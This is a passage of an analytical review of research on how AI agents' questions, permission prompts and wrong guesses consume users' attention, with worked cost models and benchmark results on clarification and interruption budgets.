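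Part of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that they may give it harder tasks, which would also lead them to step in more.

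Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But an employee who runs more sessions may still face as many demands on her attention. She would intervene about 11 times across two sessions at the earlier rate, and about 13 times across four at the later rate.

### An idle agent is not an interrupted person

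*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, data on AI use, surveys and interviews with 17 employees (Financial Express, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*). They concluded that human attention now limits how much the agents can do.

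Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) took the title of *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* from an employee's description of the experience. The 80 percent measures the agents' time, not the employees', so it does not show that agents interrupt these employees for most of the day.

Suppose the developer's agent asks about the time zone at 10:14, and she doesn't see the question until 11:00, then takes 44 seconds to read and answer it. The agent has waited about 46 minutes for less than a minute of her time. If she had answered at once, the agent would hardly have waited, but she would have had to stop working on her proposal.

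Elapsed time may also include nights, weekends and meetings. If an agent works for half of an eight-hour day and waits for the other half, and the developer leaves the session open overnight, it has waited for 20 hours out of 24, or 83 percent. She could therefore reach Anthropic's figure of 80 percent with one agent and very few questions. A developer with five agents could also reach it if one worked at a time while the other four waited for her. Both would have the same figure, although the second probably has a much harder day. Meetings may also add to the waiting time, since the median employee spent 20 percent more time in them than a year earlier.

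It is also unclear how much harm the waiting does. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent working on a document nobody needs until Friday can wait all night with almost no harm to the company, but ten minutes may be too long if a customer's website is down.

The other widely quoted figure is for "meta-work", meaning setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that it grew from 10 percent of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. This is better evidence of a burden on people, but it is a share of sessions, not working hours. Some meta-work may also save attention later, such as an agent Hochstein mentions that an employee built to sort through other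 agents' requests.

Such sorting is useful because agents convey urgency poorly. One engineer in the study compared them to children who make as much fuss about opening a juice box as about a cut finger. An employee who can't tell which requests are urgent has to look at all of them, so each one interrupts her at least briefly.

She also can't keep up by reading everything the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that at 250 words a minute, reading a week's output would take marketing staff 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every line, but with several agents, each question may require her to reconstruct a different task.

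### Approving almost everything

Permission prompts add to these demands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93 percent when discussing Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting in which software, not the user, decides whether most actions may go ahead. If that is the share of permission prompts that users accept, they accept about 13 for every one they refuse.

A 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve without looking. If seven of every 100 proposed actions were bad and users refused exactly those seven, they would have caught every bad action. If 20 were bad and users refused only seven of them, the approval rate would be the same, but 13 bad actions would have gone through. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to plant bad actions among the prompts and count how many of them users approved.

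There are still good reasons to expect frequent prompts to weaken review. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that clicking "OK" every few steps won't make people safe, though this is an opinion from experience, not a measurement. A professor at Drexel University quoted by Inc. Russia suggests how such fatigue could develop. An AI system may work reliably for months, so the employee learns that checking rarely changes the result, but she still has to step in when it fails and gets the blame. After finding little wrong in 99 prompts, the developer may approve the hundredth without checking it, even if it deletes the old database table.

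An agent could ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask once every 125 actions, few enough requests for a person to read each one properly.

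These actions can be hard to recognise. In Anthropic's study, Claude judged one action at a time. It might well classify deleting a table as reversible because most databases have backups, even if this one has none. An agent that made the same mistake would delete the table without asking.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its data suggest that people already review complex work less closely. Claude detected some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

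### Oversight and mental fatigue

A survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published in *Harvard Business Review*, suggests that supervising AI systems is tiring. Alberto reports in *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain* that BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and found that the strongest predictor of mental fatigue was how much oversight their AI systems required. Fourteen percent of those who used AI described an acute strain that BCG calls "AI brain fry", with trouble focusing, slower decisions and headaches. These workers reported 33 percent more decision fatigue and 39 percent more major errors, presumably compared with other AI users.

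These are correlations. Supervising several AI systems may exhaust people, but exhausted people may also rate the same amount of supervision as heavier. Demanding jobs could cause both the supervision and the fatigue, much as a bad morning on a hospital ward causes both interruptions and errors. The errors are also self-reported, and someone who feels foggy may remember more of them without having made more.

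According to Alberto, workers who used three or fewer agents reported gains in productivity, while those who used four or more felt less productive. Four agents that each ask one question a day probably take less attention than one that requests permission every minute, so this finding shouldn't be treated as a limit on how many agents a person can manage. In the same survey, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 percent lower, but their scores for brain fry were no better. The kind of work AI takes over may therefore matter as well as how much AI a person has to supervise.

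### Searching, asking or carrying on

If the developer's attention is scarce, the agents should use it where it helps most. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this problem mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* They illustrate it with the questions about time zones and discounts, which reach the same person at the same time.

In the model, each task has its own agent, which lacks one piece of information but may be able to find it in existing records. For instance, an old report from the finance department might show which time zone the department uses. The agent also has independent work, meaning steps that don't depend on the answer, such as laying out the sales report. Time passes in equal periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of independent work, or wait. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent does other things.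 If a search succeeds before she answers, the agent withdraws the question.

In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and, if available, answers at most one question. An agent finishes its task when it has done its independent work and has the missing information.

Wang and colleagues charge separately for four things:

- a delay cost *w* for every period in which the task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
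- a cost *c* for each search
- a cost *κ* for notifying the person of a question
- a cost *η* for the time she takes to answer it

Most earlier rules for acting or asking, including those based on the value of information, combine the disturbance of an interruption and the effort of answering into a single quantity. Separating them is more realistic. If the developer hears a notification and the agent then finds the answer itself, she has still been disturbed, but she doesn't have to work out which time zone finance prefers.

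Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. Let *p* be the probability that it is there, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if so. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance is 30 percent for the first search, 21 percent for the second and 14 percent for the third. After five failures it is about 2 percent.

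Suppose the agent has finished its independent work and already sent its question, but the person is unavailable. It should search again if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves her the work of answering, *η*, and avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If she is available half the time, *w* and *η* are both 1, and the penalty for each search is 0.1, then the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

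Whether the agent should search before asking the person depends mainly on the cost of notifying her, which represents how disruptive a notification is. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should ask at once if that cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. Wang and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them.

### When other work is a reason to ask early

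In the model, having plenty of other work can make an agent ask sooner. In one example, a single search will settle whether the information a task needs is in the records, and there is a 50 percent chance that it is. The values of *w*, *κ* and *η* are 1, *c* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5.

If the agent has no other work and searches first, the period adds 1 to its cost and the search adds 0.1. When the search fails, which happens half the time, notifying the person adds 1, an average wait of two periods adds 2 and the answer adds 1. The expected cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10.

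If the agent asks first, the notification adds 1 to the cost and the period adds another 1. Half the time the person is available and answers, which adds 1. Otherwise the agent searches, which adds 0.1, and if the search fails, as it does half the time, waiting adds 2 and the answer adds 1. The expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.30, so the agent should search first.

The same calculation for an agent with one unit of independent work left gives the second row of the table.

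| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When the agent has a unit of work left, asking first is better because it can do that work while the person answers. If it searches instead, the work has to wait. For the sales report, the agent should ask about the time zone before it starts on the layout. If the layout is finished, it should check the finance department's old reports before asking.

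Under this policy, the probability that the person has to answer a question rises from 50 to 75 percent, while the total cost falls only from 3.60 to 3.55. If notifying her cost 1.1 instead of 1, the two options would be equally good, and at any higher cost the agent should search first. Measurements of interruption are not yet precise enough to estimate the cost of a notification to within 10 percent.

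The general pattern is more robust than this example. Wang and colleagues also tried settings where agents could search repeatedly, and in at least 88 percent of them an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers. Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect, because it makes asking early less of a commitment. It never raises the total cost, but in 19 to 40 percent of the settings it led the person to give more answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

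### Why agents can't rank their questions separately

When several questions are waiting, someone has to choose which one the person sees first. A simple system, in which each agent scores its own question and the person sees the highest-scoring one first, won't always give the best order. Wang and colleagues prove this for any score based on how urgent the task is and how likely a search is to succeed.

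Their proof uses an example with three tasks. The person is always available, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and searching, notifying and answering cost very little. The task names in the table are invented, but the numbers are theirs.

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 4 | 75% |
| Sales report | 1 | 10% |
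| Newsletter | 0.5 | 0% |

If only the checkout and the sales report are waiting, the person should answer the checkout question first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135 for the reverse order. The sales report's agent searches in the meantime and will probably fail, but making that task wait another period adds little to the total.

When the newsletter joins them, she should answer the sales report first, which has a cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with the checkout. If she started with the checkout, the sales report and the newsletter would both still need her 90 percent of the time, and the newsletter would have to wait for two answers. If she starts with the sales report, the checkout's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving only the newsletter. Adding the newsletter therefore reverses the order of the other two. Their scores would stay the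 same because nothing about either has changed, so the scores can't give the right order in both cases.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a central controller that sees all the tasks. Calculating the best plan for many tasks at once takes too long, so the controller solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. Comparing each pair's solution with the two separate solutions shows how much the tasks delay each other by sharing a person. Suppose two agents can do nothing more until the same person answers them, their delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent agent first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. The controller adds up these amounts for all pairs and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

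### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested the controller on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough that they could also calculate the best possible policy. They compared the controller with four simpler policies. In one, each agent weighs its own costs but ignores the other agents. The other three are fixed rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task and never searching.

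| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the controller instead |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 0.07% | |
| Each agent weighs only its own costs | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Coordination saves 18 to 31 percent compared with the fixed rules, but only 1.1 percent on average compared with agents that sensibly weigh their own costs. So with three or four tasks, most of the benefit comes from each agent deciding well whether to search or ask, and little comes from coordination. The proof that separate scores can't be optimal is correct, but the wrong order is often only slightly worse, as in the difference between 6.100 and 6.135.

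Coordination matters more when more agents share one person. In larger simulations, the controller's advantage over uncoordinated agents grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. That advantage also depends on good estimates. When the controller underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, it did slightly worse on average than uncoordinated agents.

In a further test, real AI agents chose suppliers for four purchases at a time without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. They always judged correctly whether the documents they found settled the date. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the controller's costs were on average 11.2 percent lower than those of uncoordinated agents. The uncoordinated agents never searched and asked all four questions. With the controller, the agents searched 3.6 times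 and asked 3.0 questions on average, which left the person more available for the remaining questions. When the person was always available and searching was still expensive, there was no difference. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely. A script played the person, so the test did not measure how the questions would affect someone with other work to do.

The simulations gave little weight to her attention. In the 864 sets, the penalty was 0.1 for notifying her, 0.5 for an answer, and between 0.5 and 4 for each period of delay, depending on the task. Notifying her was therefore penalized at most a fifth as much as one period of delay. The proportions could be reversed for a developer in the middle of a difficult paragraph, with an agent whose report nobody needs until Friday, and the rule that always asks would then look worse than it does in the table.

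The model also assigns the same penalty to notifying her at every moment, so it has no breakpoints. Like Dong and colleagues' fixed penalty, it doesn't account for questions that arrive together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often check in for a while and answer several questions in one sitting, but their model treats availability in each period as independent of the last. If the developer is likely to stay for ten minutes once she opens the agents' window, the agents should have their questions ready by the time she opens it.

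Finally, every answer and successful search in the model is correct. An agent using REVOIR can act on a guess that the developer can correct later, but agents in the model never do. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this option in future work, along with the risk that the agent has to redo its work.

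## What agents lose when they guess

Unlike the agents in Wang and colleagues' model, real coding agents often guess, and their users have to deal with the resulting mistakes. Records of real sessions show how often users object to an agent's work, but not whether a question would have prevented the problem. To find out, researchers remove information from an agent's instructions and compare its results with and without questions.

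### How often users object

In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues analysed coding sessions that open-source developers chose to log publicly. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of the collection, which had grown since its first release in April to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

A language model identified three kinds of objection in the users' messages. In a *correction*, the user points out a mistake or supplies missing context, as in "you changed the wrong file". In a *rejection*, she refuses the work without saying what she wants instead, as in "undo that". In a *failure report*, she says the result doesn't work. The table shows how often users objected or stepped in during sessions with Claude Code, and how often the agent asked for clarification.

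| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| User corrected or rejected the work, or reported a failure | 45.7% |
| User stopped the agent while it was working | 4.5% |
| Agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |

Anthropic had found the opposite order for the last two, with Claude Code stopping to ask more often than users stopped it. Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for the agent's questions is much lower than Anthropic's. They appear to count only questions the agent asks through a special tool, which would leave out questions at the end of an ordinary reply.

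The 45.7 percent is not the share of guesses that were wrong, because it also counts users who changed their minds halfway through and may include reports of plain programming errors that no question would have prevented. The language model also made mistakes in judging whether users were objecting. It was right on 79 of 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 67. The figure also leaves out wrong guesses that nobody noticed and those in sessions that the developer abandoned and never saved.

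In one of the least successful sessions, a user wanted a change to an animation, and the agent edited the wrong parameter without checking its assumptions. The user corrected it repeatedly, but the agent kept changing the wrong parameter. A language model that rated the sessions gave this one 10 out of 100.

A question before the first edit might have saved some, but probably not all, of this work. The agent repeated its mistake even as the user told it what was wrong, so an answer to a question might not have helped either. Reading the code to learn what each parameter did might have worked better. In another session, a user asked for an update to a README file, the document that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The request was already complete, so the agent had nothing to ask about.

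A question could have helped more in a third session, where the user undid work the agent had already saved and asked for a completely different approach. An agent can ask which approach the user prefers before it writes any code. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason Claude Code stopped was to offer the user such a choice.

An agent can also show the user its plan. In 14.7 percent of the cases where users interrupted an agent, it had just finished a plan, although finishing a plan made up only 0.1 percent of all agent steps. These users saw something they disliked and stopped the agent before it changed any code. If the developer's agent had listed "business day: UTC" in a plan, she could have corrected it just as early, provided she read the plan.

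Developers also discarded much of the agents' code, keeping only 59.4 percent of it in the versions they saved. That percentage is a poor measure of the harm from guessing, because a developer may discard an experiment that has served its purpose, and discarded code takes little of her time unless she had to read it first.

### Tasks with missing instructions

For *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues took 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. A language model rewrote each problem's description in vaguer terms, leaving out details such as error messages and code samples. Agents then attempted the problems under three conditions: with the full description, with the vague description and no chance to ask questions, or with the vague description and a simulated user who could answer questions. The simulated user was another language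 model, which had the full description and knew which files needed changes.

In the third condition, the agents had to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more problems than with the vague description alone, up to 74 percent more, but none did as well as with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full description, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the answers.

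In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional and gave the agents either the full or the vague description. In the neutral instructions, they told an agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong ones, that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed question means that an agent with the vague description didn't ask, and a needless question means that an agent with the full description did.

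| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both Claude Sonnet models became clearly better at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones when the instructions encouraged questions, though Sonnet 3.5 also began to ask many needless ones. Under strong encouragement, Llama rarely failed to ask when information was missing, but only because it asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all, although it solves fully described problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. A model can therefore be good at solving programming problems and still fail to detect missing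 information.

The vague descriptions were vaguer than many real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that incomplete reports written by real people contained more error messages, code and links. Real omissions may therefore do less harm on average, but they may also be harder to spot, as in the developer's request for a sales report, which looks complete but lacks one detail.

Agents asked better questions when they explored the code first. The two Claude Sonnet models did this and asked about four questions per problem. Qwen asked about six, some of them about details it could have found in the code, and learned only slightly more. When the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway, so the time a real user spent answering would have been wasted.

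In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to notice at the start. Their tasks involve programming and writing database queries, and each contains obstacles, such as missing information or contradictory requirements, that an agent discovers only as it works. People checked that the obstacles were real, and the agent can't resolve them by itself.

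The models in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had complete information and 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. Trinh, Luu and colleagues later reported solve rates of 80 to 90 percent with full information and around 30 percent at best without it, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

Elfeki and colleagues describe three ways agents failed. Some formed a wrong belief and never noticed that anything was missing. Others detected high uncertainty but made the mistake anyway. A third group asked for help in such broad terms that the answer didn't remove the obstacle.

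To measure how well an agent asks, they combine two quantities. *Precision* is the share of its questions that address a real obstacle, and *recall* is the share of the obstacles that it asks about. Their score, Ask-F1, is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four obstacles. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33. An agent that asks two questions, both about real obstacles, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. A mid-sized model trained to raise this score got better at asking and at solving the tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on. So the weakness may come largely from how developers have trained their models until now.

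Every task in *HiL-Bench* needs an answer from a person, so the fall from at least 75 percent to at most 24 percent is not an estimate of what guessing does to ordinary work. Some ordinary requests are complete, and an agent can fill some of the gaps in others itself, for instance by finding the time zone in one of the finance department's old reports.

### Answers that come late

An agent may also notice a gap only after it has done a lot of work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues measured how much an answer still helps at that point. They removed one piece of information from each task, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it after a set percentage of the number of actions the agent usually needed with full instructions.

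The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks involve looking things up and acting through other software, and the code tasks involve repairing real programs. The missing information was either the goal or the source of the data.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
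|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tools, data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code, data source | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as full instructions, while an answer near the end didn't help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one correct approach, so an agent that starts on the wrong one soon uses up most of its actions. In the code tasks, agents did better with an answer at the 90 percent mark than with none, perhaps partly because an agent can rewrite code once it knows what the user wants.

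Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer, but their results for code contradict this. The clearest support is the fall from 33 to 25 percent in the tool tasks with a missing data source. Those percentages come from 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference is about two combinations. Agents also solved more code tasks with an early answer about the data source than with full instructions, presumably by chance. The downward trend is plausible, but the individual percentages are imprecise.

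Late answers also mean more wasted work. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that an agent with full instructions would not have taken. When the answer came at the 10 percent mark, none of the agent's earlier actions were of this kind, but when it came at the 90 percent mark, 22 percent were. The agent may still have learned something useful from some of them.

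An early question is also likely to disturb the developer less, because she may not have turned to her proposal yet. An agent asks better questions after exploring, which takes time, but it may be able to explore first and still ask early. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 65 steps on each of the vague software problems, so it could explore for six steps and still ask within the first tenth of the job.

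### A limit on the number of questions

An agent that asked about every uncertain detail would rarely guess wrong, but few users would put up with it. One remedy is an *interruption budget*, a cap on the number of optional questions an agent may ask in one task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight language models, including older ones such as GPT-4.1 and the recent GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6.

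The agents dealt with simulated customers in retail, air travel, telecommunications and online shopping. A shopper might write only "Find me milks & creams" and reveal her dietary requirements, preferred package size and price limit if the agent asked. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and told it to use its best judgement.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention the questions demanded. A language model acting as a judge gave each question a readability score *r* from 0 to 20 and a value score *v* from 0 to 10. The attention cost of a question is

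cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

The penalty for each question is thus one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking. A question gets a high value score only if it asks for something the task requires, the user can supply, and the agent can't find in the conversation or with its tools. A question is *avoidable* if the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer.

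Suppose the agent asked "Which time zone defines a business day?" and the judge gave the question 18 for readability and 9 for value. The question would cost 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. If the agent instead asked which database column holds the time of each order, the judge might give it 14 for readability because the sentence was full of jargon, and 1 for value because the agent could have looked in the database. That question would cost 1 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2 units.

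The table gives averages per conversation across all eight models and four domains, calculated from the totals and differences that Zhang and colleagues report. Reward is the benchmark's score for the outcome, from 0 to 100.

| Questions allowed | Reward | Attention cost | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 42.3 | 1.2 | 86% | 49% |
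| Two | 45.4 | 2.1 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |

The limits cut the attention cost by 36 to 73 percent, and agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second range sounds better than it is, because an agent that never asked questions would have kept 72 percent. Questions add only 14 points of reward in total, and a one-question limit loses half of them.

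The results also differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. With one message, agents kept 93 percent of the gain from asking in online shopping, but only 20 to 35 percent in the other three domains. The budget limits messages rather than questions, so an agent can ask a shopper about size, colour and price all at once. Such a limit suits a busy developer, because questions asked together disrupt her less. An agent could get around it by sending a long questionnaire, though the readability penalty discourages this a little.

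Instructions to ask sparingly were less effective than a limit, reducing the demand on people's attention by only 16 percent. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' rule did not reduce it at all, perhaps because the adaptation weighed the expected gain in certainty rather than in reward.

### When a user should prefer a limit

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much reward the user would give up to avoid a unit of attention cost. Zhang and colleagues call this amount λ and define the user's overall benefit as

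U = R − λA

where *R* is the reward and *A* the attention cost. The *break-even valuation* is the λ at which two policies are equally good, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in attention cost. For unlimited questions and a limit of three, it is (49.4 − 46.6) / (4.4 − 2.8), or about 1.8 points per unit. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of attention cost is better off with the limit, and one who would give up less is better off without it.

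By the same calculation, going from no questions to one gains almost 6 points per unit of attention, and going from one to two gains about 3. Further questions gain less than 2 points per unit. Agents evidently tend to ask their most useful questions first, although the limit on questions may also lead them to choose more carefully.

The best limit on questions depends on the model. Without a limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecommunications tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. For a user who values a unit at three points, the three models that ask most efficiently do best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five do best with a limit of one. Here, the reason to restrict a capable agent less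 is that its questions improve its results more, rather than that it needs less help.

### Which questions tire people

The attention cost comes from a language model's scores, so Zhang and colleagues checked those scores against people's judgements. Two annotators compared pairs of questions and chose the more readable or the more justified one. The model agreed with them 90 percent of the time on both criteria, about as often as they agreed with each other.

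Two other annotators then read 120 pairs of whole conversations and said which conversation in each pair would be more tiring for the user. In half of the pairs, the agent had asked the same number of questions in both conversations, and the annotators chose the one with the higher attention cost in 75 percent of their answers, excluding ties. When the numbers differed, they chose the conversation with more questions only 62.5 percent of the time. This supports Wang and colleagues' doubts about judging an agent by how many questions it asks.

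Almost all the agreement came from the value score. Used alone, it matched the annotators' choices in 74 percent of answers, while readability alone matched 57 percent, which could be chance. Conversations therefore seem to be tiring because of avoidable questions. But the test of readability was weak, because the paired conversations had similarly readable questions. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs with a clear difference in attention cost, so the measure would probably do worse on random pairs.

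This check is better than none, and most work on clarifying questions lacks one. But the annotators were reading about somebody else's conversation. They could tell that giving the same telephone number twice would be irritating, but they couldn't tell how it feels to stop writing a proposal to give it again.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a *memory-guided review*. Before an optional question reaches the user, the agent's language model reviews it in a separate step, using a verbatim record of everything the user has said and a summary of the task and what the agent has found with its tools. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already available.

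With the same budgets, the review cut the demand on people's attention by another 13 percent, while the average reward fell slightly, from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20 percent of the questions with low value scores and 5 percent of those with high scores. It added about eight seconds of computing per conversation, which a developer busy with a proposal would not notice.

The review needs a lasting record of earlier answers. Without one, it removed good and bad questions at about the same rate, and agents earned less reward for the same demand on people's attention. In the telecommunications tasks, agents often had to ask customers to identify their phone line. With GPT-6-Astra and no lasting record, 36 percent of these questions were repeats. Letting the review see more of the recent conversation reduced this to 18 percent, and a lasting record of the customer's answers reduced it to 1 percent.

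In the shopping tasks, the review often mistakenly treated the shopper's size as known if a product page listed the available waist sizes, and blocked the agent's question about it. Almost 95 percent of the questions it blocked in these tasks concerned something the shopper had not yet told the agent. The developer's agent would make the same mistake if it saw that the database stores times in UTC and concluded that she wanted business days in UTC.

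Zhang and colleagues then required the review to give a specific reason for blocking a question, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. This raised the shopping reward by 5.2 points in a test with three models, but the same rule seemed to lower the reward in preliminary tests on retail tasks.

Even without a limit, agents found out only 31 percent of what the shoppers had kept to themselves. For these shoppers, unasked questions were a bigger problem than needless ones. The average value score doesn't reflect this, because an agent that asks one excellent question scores high no matter how many other necessary questions it leaves out.

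### Simulated customers and busy developers

The simulated customers answered promptly no matter how often the agents had already asked. They had no other work to lose their place in, so the attention cost doesn't depend on when a question arrives. The question about the time zone would count as 1.2 units whether the developer was between tasks or in the middle of a difficult sentence.

This is a reasonable simplification for customer service. A customer who has opened a chat window to return a pair of trousers is already paying attention to the conversation, like a developer who is watching her agent. But a busy developer also has to leave her proposal and find her place again for each message. A realistic measure for her would count every message as more than one unit, so the surcharges would matter less by comparison and a limit would look better than it does in the table.

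In the experiments, however, an agent got its answer before it did anything else. If the developer doesn't see the question for 40 minutes, the agent either waits or carries on with a guess, and her answer may be much less useful by the time she replies. An agent that can ask only a few questions also has a reason to save them for later, when answers tend to be less useful.

The results also depend on how forthcoming the simulated customers are. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some tests with the benchmark's original instructions for these customers, GPT-6-Astra's attention cost with no limit on questions fell by 47 percent. With a one-question limit, the memory-guided review raised the model's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what they were asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the original instructions. Nobody knows which version is closer to real customers.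 Real users may also not know the answer to a question, as when the developer has to find out which time zone the finance department uses.

Zhang and colleagues' budget excluded messages that company policy required, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations. Each conversation contained three or four of these. If each counts as one unit, the savings from the limits fall from 36–73 percent to 17–38 percent. A coding agent's permission prompts are similar. Limiting the agent's clarifying questions won't reduce interruptions much if the developer must still approve every command.

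It is just as hard to say what the lost reward would mean to a real user. In a task that an agent either passes or fails, losing two points means one more failure in 50 attempts. Every failure on the benchmark counts as final and equally bad, so a time zone error that the developer spots in the first report would lower the score as much as one that leads to months of wrong late-payment charges. In *SWE-chat*, however, users constantly corrected the agents' work and carried on, so many wrong guesses led to another message and some rework.

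## Estimating the price of a question and of a wrong guess

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an agent has to measure the interruption and the rework it might prevent in the same unit. Minutes of the user's working time are a good choice, because a developer spends them both answering questions and repairing mistakes. Research on interruptions reports some results in minutes, but many in other units. The table lists the main cases and shows whether each best fits a user who is watching the agent, busy with other work, or away.

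| Who was interrupted | What researchers measured | Result | Closest situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in three laboratory experiments | Extra time before the first action | 0.6 to 3.7 seconds | Busy |
| Students in the UNRAVEL task | Wrong steps after a 4.4-second interruption | 5.8%, compared with 1.8% otherwise | Busy |
| Office workers rating their interruptibility (Tanaka and colleagues) | Time to the next action | 3.8 to 4.6 seconds, compared with 3.6 after an ordinary switch | Busy |
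| Office workers under observation (Mark and colleagues, 2005) | Return time | 25 minutes 26 seconds | Busy |
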